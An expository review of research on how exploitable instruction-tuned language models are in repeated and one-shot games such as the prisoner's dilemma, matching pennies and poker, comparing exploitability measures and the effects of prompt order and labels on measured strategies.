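# How exploitable instruction-tuned language models are in strategic games, and how this varies across models

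## Games, strategies and the stages of training a model

A language model is exploitable in a game when an opponent who knows or learns how it plays can take advantage of its habits. The model may choose predictably, such as by always picking the option that the prompt lists first, or it may keep cooperating with an opponent who cheats. Researchers measure exploitability by having models play small games from economics, where they can count every point gained and lost. Most of the models they test are instruction-tuned, which means that developers first trained them on large amounts of text and then trained them further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

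In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026), Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda had two small models play an eight-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect, and they score as follows.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3 points each | model 0, opponent 5 |
| Model defects | model 5, opponent 0 | 1 point each |

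Qwen 3.5-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, finished on average 5.000 points a round behind its adversarial opponents. The game cannot produce a larger gap. To reach it the opponent must score 5 and the model 0 in every round, and that takes a model that keeps cooperating with somebody who defects every time. The paper does not print the moves, so this is a reading of the score, but another score points the same way. For Google's Gemma 4 E4B-it the appendix gives a gap of 0.625, which is 5 points spread over eight rounds. A player loses exactly that much by cooperating once, getting burned, and defecting from then on. (The main results table has 0.703 for the same model, so the paper's own figures do not quite agree.)

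However, Qwen earned 1.641 points a round against a pool of mostly reciprocating opponents. Steady cooperation would have earned it about 3 points a round from most of them, so Qwen was not simply generous to everybody.

### Players, payoffs and best responses

In game theory, a player is anyone or anything that makes choices, and a payoff is the number a player receives once everyone has chosen. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action, while a mixed strategy divides it among two or more.

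Rock-paper-scissors shows why a player would randomise. Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner one point, and one player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, earning an average of 0.25 points a round. Always throwing rock would break even and always throwing scissors would lose 0.25, so paper is the best response, meaning the strategy that earns an opponent the most against a fixed strategy. Against a player who throws each shape a third of the time, every strategy earns zero on average. When both players use this equal mix, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. A set of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium.

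In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player has no reason to randomise. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and each player gets 1 point when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum because one side's gain is always the other side's loss. The prisoner's dilemma is general-sum, so the players' combined payoff depends on what they do. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) study social dilemmas, a class of general-sum games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. They point out that rational opponents will exploit a player who cooperates unconditionally. A player who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma can never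 fall behind, but will collect only 1 point a round against a sensible opponent. Exploitability is therefore harder to interpret here than in rock-paper-scissors, because a player who always defects can't be exploited but still scores badly.

Repeating the game can sustain cooperation, because players can base each choice on what happened before. The best-known rule for doing so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Whether such rules make sense depends on whether the players know when the game will end. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) notes that a rational player defects throughout if the number of rounds is known. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both players defect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

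Suppose instead that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Cooperating forever earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which is 3/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start earns 5 once and 1 a round afterwards, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is one half or more. The highest and lowest payoffs must also add up to less than twice the reward for mutual cooperation, a condition that *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens* (2025) includes in its definition of the repeated game. Here 5 + 0 is less than 6, so two players together earn less by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating.

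Models can reproduce this reasoning in words. In a transcript from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a Gemini model opens with cooperation, weighs 5 points now against 3 points per round later, and cites tit-for-tat. But its arithmetic is inconsistent. It puts the chance of the game ending after each round at 75 percent and the expected length at four rounds, when that chance gives an average of 1.33 rounds. With that chance of ending, δ is one quarter, which is too low to support the argument for cooperating.

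### In what sense a language model has a strategy

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it usually draws the next token at random from those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities by making each one proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's raw score. If a model favours "cooperate" over "defect" by 80 to 20 at T = 1, the split becomes about 94 to 6 at T = 0.5 and 67 to 33 at T = 2. At a temperature of zero, the most likely token is always chosen, even if it is only slightly more likely than the others.

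Researchers have a model play a game by describing the game in text. Akata and colleagues gave the model the rules, the history so far and a question asking for its next choice. They repeated this for ten rounds, adding both players' moves to the history after each one. They named the options F and J so that loaded words such as "defect" would not influence the answer. The model's strategy is the probability with which it chooses each option under such a prompt, just as choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is a strategy in that game. Calling this a strategy does not imply that the model has an intention or plan.

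Many current models can write out reasoning before they answer, and then the probability of an action is an average over everything the model might have written on the way:

P(action | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(action | prompt, reasoning)

A model's final answer may be nearly certain given one line of reasoning and still vary from run to run because the reasoning varies. This built-in randomness doesn't seem to make language models natural players of mixed strategies. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise, with no opponent and nothing at stake. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B each picked the likelier letter in all 3,840 of their replies where the two probabilities differed, even when told to pick it only two thirds of the time. Access to a random-number tool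 largely fixed the problem in this task, so the models could carry out a mixture once they had random numbers to use.

The strategy also changes with the prompt, including parts unrelated to the game. Foster also ran matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. With symmetric payoffs and reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B, as the player who wins on a match, chose whichever option was listed first in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster varied the order, the model chose each option exactly half the time overall, but an opponent who has seen the prompt can win every round.

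Prompt wording also affects cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but not for every model. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares different formats for the persona, a short description of the character a model is to play, while keeping the content equivalent. Changing the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points and DeepSeek V3.2's by about 1. A claim that a model "cooperates" is therefore incomplete without the prompt and settings.

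In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule for choosing each move based on the history of play, and an opponent can learn a good deal from even a crude summary of it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) computed how often each of 25 models cooperated after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after cooperation and 4.5 percent after defection, which is close to tit-for-tat, although Affonso ran the frontier models only once per condition. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated 14.3 percent of the time after cooperation and 22.2 percent after defection, so an opponent gets more cooperation from it by defecting.

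### Base models and starting checkpoints

Developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the network's weights until it predicts the next token well across a large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train this base model on prompts paired with good answers.

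In preference optimisation, people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some methods first fit a separate reward model to these judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems. Models also learn much of their habit of reasoning before answering from this training. Companies order and combine these methods differently, and rarely publish the full details.

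Each training stage might affect how a model plays. Pre-training text very probably contains discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so Piche and colleagues removed the game's name and relabelled the actions A and B. Preference optimisation rewards agreeable answers, and this agreeableness could carry over into games. This is plausible, but testing it requires comparing the same model before and after each stage.

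The word "base" makes such comparisons easy to get wrong. In their tables, Arumugam and colleagues use "Base" for off-the-shelf models without their own fine-tuning. One of these is Gemma 4 E4B-it, which Google had already instruction-tuned, as the "it" in its name indicates. "Starting checkpoint" is a clearer name for the version a study starts training from. The difference between the "Base" row and the rows below it shows the effect of Arumugam and colleagues' training, which was supervised fine-tuning on some 32,000 examples of play followed by reinforcement learning. It doesn't show the effect of Google's instruction tuning, which may already have made Gemma easier or harder to exploit.

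### Winning is a different question

A player's winning rate depends on the opponents. Someone who always throws paper wins often against people who favor rock, but loses every round to an opponent who notices and throws scissors. An equal mix of rock, paper and scissors wins only a third of its rounds against any opponent, though no opponent can do better than break even against it on average.

Tit-for-tat never defects more often than its opponent, so it can never outscore an opponent in a match, and its winning rate is zero. But it also never falls more than 5 points behind, however long the match lasts. It loses 5 points on the first defection in a run, when it is still cooperating, and regains them when the opponent goes back to cooperating, because it is still copying the last defection. It would therefore rank at the bottom by matches won, but near the top by how little an opponent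 can take from it.

High scores can mislead in the same way. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), a small study of five open models, found that Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct cooperated in all 100 rounds and earned 300 points, the highest total of the five. It scored this well because the other player, running on the same model, also cooperated. Under the study's payoffs (4, 3, 1 and 0), the same behaviour against a player who always defected would have earned Qwen nothing and the defector 400 points.

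In one of Arumugam and colleagues' results, supervised fine-tuning made a model more exploitable without changing its score relative to its opponents. In a negotiation over books, hats and balls, Qwen 3.5-4B had a relative score of +0.12 both before and after fine-tuning, on a scale from −1 to +1, but the advantage that adversarial opponents gained over it rose from 0.78 to 1.72 points. The model had trouble with the game's answer format, so the sizes of these numbers deserve some caution.

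The score leaves out opponents that adapt, a role language models can fill themselves. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies a reasoning model playing prisoner's dilemmas against opponents with fixed rules, which it has to infer from play. In one example, from round 14 of a game against an unconditional cooperator, the model's estimated probability of defecting rises sharply once it concludes in its reasoning that the other side always cooperates. Training can produce this kind of exploitation on a larger scale. Piche and colleagues report that agents trained by reinforcement learning for their own payoff exploited OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which cooperated too readily at its low reasoning setting.

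The practical worry is that opponents could exploit agents that bargain and buy on someone's behalf. Affonso notes that Perplexity's shopping assistant already makes purchases for its users, and that marketplaces with AI agents on both sides are emerging. A person who delegates a negotiation to a model also takes on the model's habits, which others can learn. Thousands of buyers may be running copies of one model under similar prompts, so they may share weaknesses that would vary among human buyers. Foster argues that an opponent can use relatively few observations of a model's choices to find replies that earn more than the equilibrium payoff, and that experience gained against one copy could then help against the rest. How much it would help depends on whether the habits persist when the prompt and setting change, which Foster leaves open.

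## Choosing a measure of exploitability

Researchers use "exploitability" for several quantities. In two-player zero-sum games, these mostly differ by a factor of two, so a reader who knows the definitions can convert between them. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, they have different scales and zero points, and which of two strategies is easier to exploit can depend on the quantity used.

### Loss below the value of a zero-sum game

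Every two-player zero-sum game has a value, written v*. It is the average payoff that a player can guarantee and that a perfect opponent will not let them exceed. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure a strategy by how far its worst-case payoff falls below that value:

loss(σ) = v* − min over τ of u(σ, τ)

Here σ is the strategy under test, τ is any strategy the opponent might use, and u is the tested player's average payoff. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) instead subtracts the opponent's equilibrium payoff from its best-response payoff. The result is the same because one player's loss is the other's gain. A player scores well if an opponent who knows its strategy can't earn more than the equilibrium payoff, even if the player never exploits weak opponents.

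The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero. The rock-heavy player from the earlier example throws rock half the time. The best response is to always throw paper, against which the player loses an average of 0.25 a round, so their loss is 0.25. A player who always throws rock has a loss of 1, the most the game allows.

A game's value isn't always zero. In Kuhn poker, a betting game with three cards, the player who acts first loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average even when both sides play perfectly. A model that loses exactly that much from the first seat against a best-responding opponent has a loss of zero relative to the game's value. If each model plays both seats equally often, the values for the two seats cancel and no adjustment is needed.

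The hardest part of the formula is the minimum over every possible opponent, and testing against one strong opponent can't replace it. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is perfect play, yet it only breaks even against someone who always throws rock. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) shows the same limitation with language models. Ten models played 27 computer-generated card games against equilibrium strategies. The five frontier models broke even, at −0.004 chips a deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. Breaking even means that almost every move was a best response to the equilibrium, but the models typically didn't mix their moves as an equilibrium player would.

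An opponent playing a best response gained about 0.06 chips a deal from that against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest when Shadarevian and colleagues held a model's other moves at equilibrium. These figures can't be all of the models' exploitability, because the weakest models already lose 0.88 chips a deal to an opponent who doesn't try to exploit them, and a true best response would win at least that much.

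Timbers and colleagues report both numbers for an agent they trained by a standard reinforcement learning method to play Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck. A near-equilibrium strategy won 0.72 a game against the agent. A best response would have won about 2.39 a game, averaged over the two seats, which is slightly more than a best response would win against a player who picks moves at random. Judging the agent by the head-to-head result alone would badly underestimate its weakness.

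Even the exact loss doesn't show how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, since a best response beats each every time. They suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs before it finds the winning line. This seems important for language models too, because a habit that takes thousands of games to discover is less of a worry than one that any opponent can predict from the prompt.

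### NashConv, and one word with several meanings

The loss describes one player's strategy. Much of the literature instead measures a set of strategies, one for each player, by adding up what every player could gain by switching to a best response:

NashConv(σ) = Σ over players i of [best-response payoff of i − actual payoff of i]

NashConv is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), a software library of games and algorithms, includes NashConv and a version for two-player constant-sum games that divides it by two. Timbers and colleagues call this version per-player average exploitability. NashConv is practical in zero-sum games because the two players' values cancel out, so a researcher can compute it without first solving the game.

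But NashConv belongs to the whole set of strategies, and this makes it a poor label for a single model. Take the rock-heavy player again:

| The rock-heavy player faces | NashConv | Per-player average |
|---|---|---|
| the equal mix | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| a copy of itself | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| constant paper | 1.25 | 0.625 |

The rock-heavy strategy is the same in every row. NashConv is high against constant paper because the rock-heavy player could improve its payoff from −0.25 to 1 by throwing scissors. The paper player is already exploiting the rock-heavy strategy as much as possible, so it has nothing to gain by switching. Of these pairings, only the strategy's pairing with a copy of itself gives a per-player average equal to its own loss of 0.25. A study that uses NashConv for one model should therefore say that it comes from self-play, or just report the loss.

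Papers also differ in what they call these measures. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses "exploitability" for the sum of the players' possible gains, without dividing by the number of players, and *ApproxED* (2023) treats exploitability and NashConv as two names for one measure. For two copies of the rock-heavy player, both definitions give 0.5, while the per-player average is 0.25. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) defines exploitability as the largest gain available to any one player. The difference between the sum and the maximum matters more in games with more players. If ten players could each gain 0.1, the sum is 1 and the maximum is 0.1.

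*Preference-CFR* (2024) uses "exploitability" for two-player games and "NashConv" for games with more players. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) states that the traditional definition of exploitability covers only two-player zero-sum games, and extends it to other games. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a replication study, had to convert results to one convention because the original papers reported either exploitability or NashConv, sometimes in poker units such as thousandths of a blind per hand. These differences affect comparisons of numbers from different papers, but not the ranking of models within one study.

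### Three measures for the prisoner's dilemma

In a general-sum game, an opponent trying to maximize its own payoff may play differently from one trying to minimize the model's. A researcher has to decide what to measure, and there are three common choices.

A player's security level is the payoff they can guarantee whatever the opponent does. The shortfall below it is

shortfall(σ) = security level − min over τ of u(σ, τ)

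In a zero-sum game, the security level equals the value of the game, so the shortfall is the same as the loss described earlier. A player keeps the shortfall low by never accepting less than they could have guaranteed.

The opponent's gain over a reference payoff is

gain(σ) = max over τ of w(τ, σ) − r

where w is the opponent's payoff and r is some benchmark, such as what the opponent would earn in equilibrium. This is low when nobody has much reason to study the model.

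The payoff gap is w − u, the opponent's payoff minus the model's own in the same match. A model can keep the gap low by not falling behind its opponent, even if both players do badly.

Consider eight rounds of the prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1 and 0 points) against an opponent who always defects. A player who always cooperates gets 0 in every round while the defector gets 5. Tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other seven, or 7/8 a round, and the defector gets 5 + 7 = 12 points, or 12/8 a round. A player who always defects gets 1, and so does the opponent. The security level is 1, because always defecting guarantees it and a constant defector lets nobody have more. Per round, this gives:

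| Strategy | Own payoff | Defector's payoff | Payoff gap | Shortfall below security level | Defector's payoff minus 3 | Defector's payoff minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.875 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The last two columns use two plausible benchmarks, the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. All the measures rank the strategies in the same order here, but their values differ widely. The payoff gap for always cooperating is five times the shortfall because it includes the defector's gain as well as the cooperator's loss. Two of the strategies have negative exploitability when mutual cooperation is the benchmark.

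A constant defector does as much damage to tit-for-tat as any opponent can, but the best response is to cooperate for seven rounds and defect only in the last, when tit-for-tat can't retaliate. That earns 7 × 3 + 5 = 26 points, or 3.25 a round, and leaves tit-for-tat with 21 points, or 2.625 a round. Defecting from the seventh round on would earn only 24. The payoff gap is 0.625, the same as against the constant defector, although tit-for-tat now earns three times as much. The payoff gap does not reflect that difference, which would matter a great deal to the person whose money is at stake.

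NashConv also gives odd results in this game. Two players who always cooperate could each gain 2 points a round by defecting, so their NashConv is 4. If one of them switches to always defecting, that player outscores the other 5 to 0 each round, but NashConv falls to 1 because the defector can't do any better and the cooperator could gain only 1 point by defecting too.

Arumugam and colleagues define exploitability in two inconsistent ways. In describing their method, they define it as the adversaries' payoff minus a "fair" payoff, which in the prisoner's dilemma is the 3 points for mutual cooperation. In their list of reported metrics, they define it as the amount by which adversaries outscore the model. The first measure cannot exceed 2, so the 5.000 they report for Qwen 3.5-4B must use the second.

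Even then, Qwen's 5.000 doesn't quite fit. The appendix lists two adversaries for this game, one that always defects and one that alternates. A model that cooperated in every round would finish 5 points a round behind the defector but only 2.5 behind the alternator, for an average of 3.75. The evaluation may have used only the constant defector, or 5.000 may be a total for the match. If it is a total, Qwen lost no more than tit-for-tat does and was hardly exploitable. Studies could avoid this ambiguity by reporting both players' raw payoffs for each opponent, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

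### When the measures disagree

The matching-pennies game in Foster's experiments is general-sum, and here the choice of measure changes the ranking. In one version, the row player chooses Top or Bottom and the column player chooses Left or Right, with these prizes (row's first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $800, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

In equilibrium the row player picks Top half the time and expects $187.50, which is also the row player's security level. The column player picks Left one time in eight and expects $150. A short calculation gives the exploitability of three strategies for the row player:

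| Row player's strategy | Most that column can earn | Column's gain over $150 | Least that row can get | Row's shortfall below $187.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half the time | $150 | $0 | $150 | $37.50 |
| Top one time in eight | $187.50 | $37.50 | $187.50 | $0 |
| Top every time | $200 | $50 | $100 | $87.50 |

The equilibrium strategy scores perfectly when measured by the opponent's gain, but not when measured by the shortfall. The reverse is true of picking Top one time in eight. The measures disagree because an equilibrium mix in a general-sum game only has to make the opponent indifferent between their options, and need not protect the player who uses it.

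The language models did badly by either standard when they reasoned without a random-number tool. All six chose Top in at least 95 percent of their replies in this version of the game, which is close to the bottom row of the table. Foster reports the opponent's gain for models that had the tool. Averaged over both roles and all versions of the game, an opponent could earn about 4 to 14 percent more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the models. For the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was not distinguishable from zero.

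The best measure depends on what it will be used for. The opponent's gain is the reward for learning a model's habits, so it suits a study of whether anyone will bother to learn them. The shortfall is what the model's user stands to lose, which seems closer to the harm when an agent bargains on someone's behalf. The payoff gap is the easiest to compute and probably the least informative of the three.

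### Why a perfect score can be a bad result

Always defecting gets a perfect score on the shortfall, the payoff gap and NashConv in self-play, so a study that selected models on exploitability alone would pick it. But against a tit-for-tat player it earns 12 points over 8 rounds, or 1.5 a round, when cooperating would have earned it 3 a round.

The remedy is to report exploitability alongside the payoff that the model earns with cooperative partners that reciprocate. If the partner always cooperates, always defecting earns 5 points a round, so the payoff measure would favor the strategy it is meant to detect. With tit-for-tat as the partner, always cooperating and tit-for-tat both earn 3 points a round.

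*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) goes one step further and reports three scores for each strategy: how it does against a copy of itself, how it does against a pure defector, and whether it gives its partner a reason to cooperate. In the eight-round game, they might look like this:

| Strategy | Payoff with a copy of itself | Payoff against a defector, minus 1 | What a partner gains by always cooperating instead of always defecting |
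|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | −0.125 | 1.5 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The middle column is the shortfall with its sign reversed. The last column distinguishes a model that happens to be cooperating from one that makes cooperation worthwhile for others, which neither exploitability nor cooperative payoff does.

The experiments in that paper show why the extra scores are necessary. They test strategies in two more complicated social dilemmas, in which players move around and act over many steps. A version of tit-for-tat built on neural networks mostly cooperated with itself, resisted exploitation by defectors and gave partners a reason to cooperate. A "grim" strategy, which is supposed to cooperate until the other side defects and then never again, behaved almost exactly like pure defection, which its score against a defector would not have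 revealed.

Language models can show a milder form of the same problem. In a repeated auction, Arumugam and colleagues reduced the payoff gap of Gemma 4 E4B-it to zero with supervised fine-tuning, which they attributed to overly cautious bidding. A later version of the model had a gap of 0.021 but earned 0.750 a round, compared with 0.646 for the cautious version. Most people would prefer the later version, even though it scores worse on exploitability.

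Reporting the payoff with cooperative partners and the payoff gap in separate columns avoids having to choose a weight between them. If they are combined into one score, such as the payoff minus a weight times the gap, the ranking depends on the weight. For example, when the partner plays tit-for-tat and the adversary always defects, tit-for-tat scores 3 minus 0.625 times the weight, and always defecting scores 1.5. The two strategies tie at a weight of 2.4, and always defecting scores higher at any larger weight. Arumugam and colleagues also put a weight of 2.4 on exploitability in this game, although their score has other terms and a wider mix of partners.

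### Averaging over games

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten leaves the best responses unchanged but makes every measure above ten times as large. Foster ran each game with base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000, and a tenfold increase moved no model's average choices by more than 4.4 percentage points. In an average of the opponent's dollar gains across the three prize levels, the $1,000 games would carry 90 percent of the weight. Dividing by the opponent's equilibrium payoff, as Foster does, removes the effect of scale when all payoffs are positive, but it can't be used in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium payoff is zero.

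Dividing by the payoff range, the highest payoff minus the lowest, works in any game but has two problems. First, the players may have different ranges. In the matching-pennies game above, the column player's payoffs span $100 and the row player's span $700, so a gain of $50 is either half of the range or 7 percent of it. Second, the largest value a measure can take may be smaller than the range. Always throwing rock in rock-paper-scissors loses 1 point out of a range of 2, or 0.5. Always cooperating with a defector in the prisoner's dilemma has a shortfall of 1 out of a range of 5, or 0.2. Both are as exploitable as their games allow, yet the prisoner's dilemma would count for less than half as much in an average. Dividing by the largest value that the measure can take in each game puts both at 1 and is probably the better default.

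Other studies scale payoffs by how much is typically at stake. In Shadarevian and colleagues' full tournament of 50 games, the gap in chips between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as large on the eight hardest games as on all 50. After they divided each game's payoffs by their standard deviation under random play, the ratio fell to 1.35. So a good part of the wider gap on the hardest games came from larger stakes rather than difficulty.

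Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, where they compare search algorithms across games. They divide each improvement by the distance between a reference algorithm's score and the highest possible score, then take the mean of the middle half of the games so that outliers do not dominate. That last step would be a mistake for exploitability, because it could discard the one game in which a model loses everything, which is the game an opponent would choose to play.

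A plain average across games can also mislead. In Arumugam and colleagues' study of five games, the average unscaled payoff gap of Gemma 4 E4B-it rose from about 0.21 to 1.93 after supervised fine-tuning. The increase came entirely from two negotiation games, where the gap rose to 3.0 and 6.0, and one of these has much larger payoffs than the other games. The gap fell to zero in the auction and in Kuhn poker, and stayed the same in the prisoner's dilemma.

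An average over several adversaries can likewise only understate exploitability, which is defined by the worst opponent. Arumugam and colleagues try to deal with this by computing the gap for each adversary before averaging. But they play 20 episodes against each, and with equal numbers this gives the same result as pooling all the episodes, unless they also set negative gaps to zero before averaging. They may well do so, because they report gaps of exactly 0.000 in Kuhn poker, where the luck of the cards should produce at least a small nonzero gap. Either way, the result for the worst adversary should be reported alongside the average.

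Averaging a model's choices over prompts can reduce its measured exploitability to zero even when an opponent could exploit it. In the symmetric version of Foster's game, Gemma 4 31B tends to pick the option listed first. Pooled over both listing orders, its choices match the equilibrium mix, so an opponent appears to have nothing to gain. But an opponent who sees the prompt earns a third more than the equilibrium payoff every time. The calculation therefore has to find the best response for each prompt first, as Foster does, and then average the results.

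## Estimating a model's strategy from its answers

Every measure in the previous section assumes the strategy is known, but researchers can only infer a language model's strategy from its answers. Those answers depend on prompt details unrelated to the game, and averaging the answers can hide this dependence. Foster's study of matching pennies handles these problems more carefully than most, and its appendix gives enough detail to check each step of the reasoning.

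### The game and the prompt

The game has two players, Row and Column, and a multiplier k that changes only one of Row's prizes. In the table, u is the base prize and Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

With k = 8 and u = $100, this is the game analysed earlier. Let p be the probability that Row chooses Top. Column then earns (2 − p)u on average from Left and (1 + p)u from Right. These are equal only when p is one half. At any other value, Column can exploit Row by choosing whichever earns more. The calculation doesn't involve Row's prizes, so in equilibrium Row chooses Top half the time whatever k is. The same calculation for Column gives a probability of 1/k for Left, which is 50, 25 and 12.5 percent for the study's k values of 2, 4 and 8.

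A Row player who goes after the large prize will therefore choose Top more often as k rises, even though the equilibrium probability of choosing Top stays the same. People do this too. The game comes from a 2001 study by economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which 96 percent of subjects chose Top in the version equivalent to k = 8.

Foster's prompt describes a one-time, simultaneous choice against "another participant", lists what both players earn in each outcome, and labels the actions with letters. It doesn't mention equilibrium, suggest randomising, or tell the model to maximise its earnings. By contrast, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, told 20 models to reason about the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors before choosing. All 20 correctly described the equilibrium as an equal mix of the three moves, but nearly all then chose unevenly. This is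 good evidence that models don't follow an equilibrium they have just stated, but it doesn't show how they would play without that instruction.

Neutral letters don't disguise a well-known game. Gemini 3.8 Flash named Goeree or Holt in 42 percent of its replies as Row at k = 4 and a base prize of $100. At k = 4, it chose Top in 64 percent of its replies across all base prizes, while the other five models each chose it in at least 97 percent. The two facts may be connected. Ruling out recognition would require less familiar payoffs.

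### Labels and listing order

Models' choices depend partly on how a prompt labels the actions and which action it lists first. Foster used three pairs of letters (J and F, K and Q, W and Z), assigned each pair to the actions both ways round, and listed the actions in both orders, making 12 versions of every prompt. When the models answered without reasoning, Qwen3.8 27B chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was labelled J than when it was labelled F. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open-weight model from Nvidia, chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W.

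Gemma 4 31B's choices depended mainly on the order in which the prompt listed the options. When it answered immediately as Row, with k = 4 and a base prize of $100, it always chose Top if Top was listed first and never if Top was listed second. Pooled across both orders, it chose Top exactly 50 percent of the time, which is also the equilibrium share. A study that used only one order would have reported 100 percent or zero.

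At k = 2, the pooled share of Top gives no information about a model's strategy, because it comes out at about one half whatever the model does. Swapping both players' actions leaves the payoffs unchanged in that version, so a prompt that lists Top first is word for word the same as another that lists Bottom first. With reasoning on, the other models nearly always chose the first-listed option as Row, as Gemma did. Qwen did so in 1,432 of 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438, and each of the three frontier models in 348 to 355 of 360.

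This explains the one-third gain mentioned earlier. Against the model's answer shares pooled across prompt orders, either action earns an opponent 1.5u, as in equilibrium. But an opponent who knows which option the prompt lists first can mismatch the model's choice nearly every time and earn 2u, or 33 percent more. A deployed agent's prompt has only one order, so the per-prompt figure is the relevant one.

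Order bias differs between models, so a researcher can't subtract the same correction from all of them. Guo and colleagues replaced rock, paper and scissors with meaningless ten-letter strings and tested four models on all six orders of the strings. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose the first string too often, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 preferred the middle one. With the ordinary names, 11 of the 20 models favoured rock in every order. GPT-4.5 tended to choose whatever beats the first-listed action. It picked paper about 70 percent of the time when the list began with rock, apparently because it treated the first item as the opponent's likely move.

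These biases matter most when nothing else separates the options. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to choose between two words with equal probability, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "sun" over "moon" 98 percent of the time. When they lowered the stated probability of the first-listed word to 49 percent, the model never chose it in any of the 11 pairs. In Foster's game, order made little difference to most reasoning models at k = 4 and k = 8, where their reasoning favoured one action. Nemotron was the exception and chose the first-listed action in 95.5 percent of its replies as Column. So counterbalancing is most important in symmetric games such as rock-paper-scissors, which are also the usual tests of whether models can randomise.

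### Token probabilities or repeated answers

When an open-weight model answers with a single word, a researcher can read the probability of each action directly from the model's output. This takes one pass and has no sampling error. However, the same word can appear as different tokens, such as "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) therefore adds up the probabilities of the common variants.

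The first token is not always a reliable guide to the answer, because a model may begin with a phrase such as "I would choose", or refuse. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with written answers to multiple-choice questions. It found that the probabilities heavily misrepresented what instruction-tuned models wrote, and depended more on the prompt's format than the written answers did. *Look at the Text* (2024) found written answers more robust than first-token probabilities to changes in the question, except in one model where the two methods mostly agreed. If the model reasons before answering, the first token is part of the reasoning, and researchers cannot add up the probabilities of everything the model might write. They have to ask the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and count the answers.

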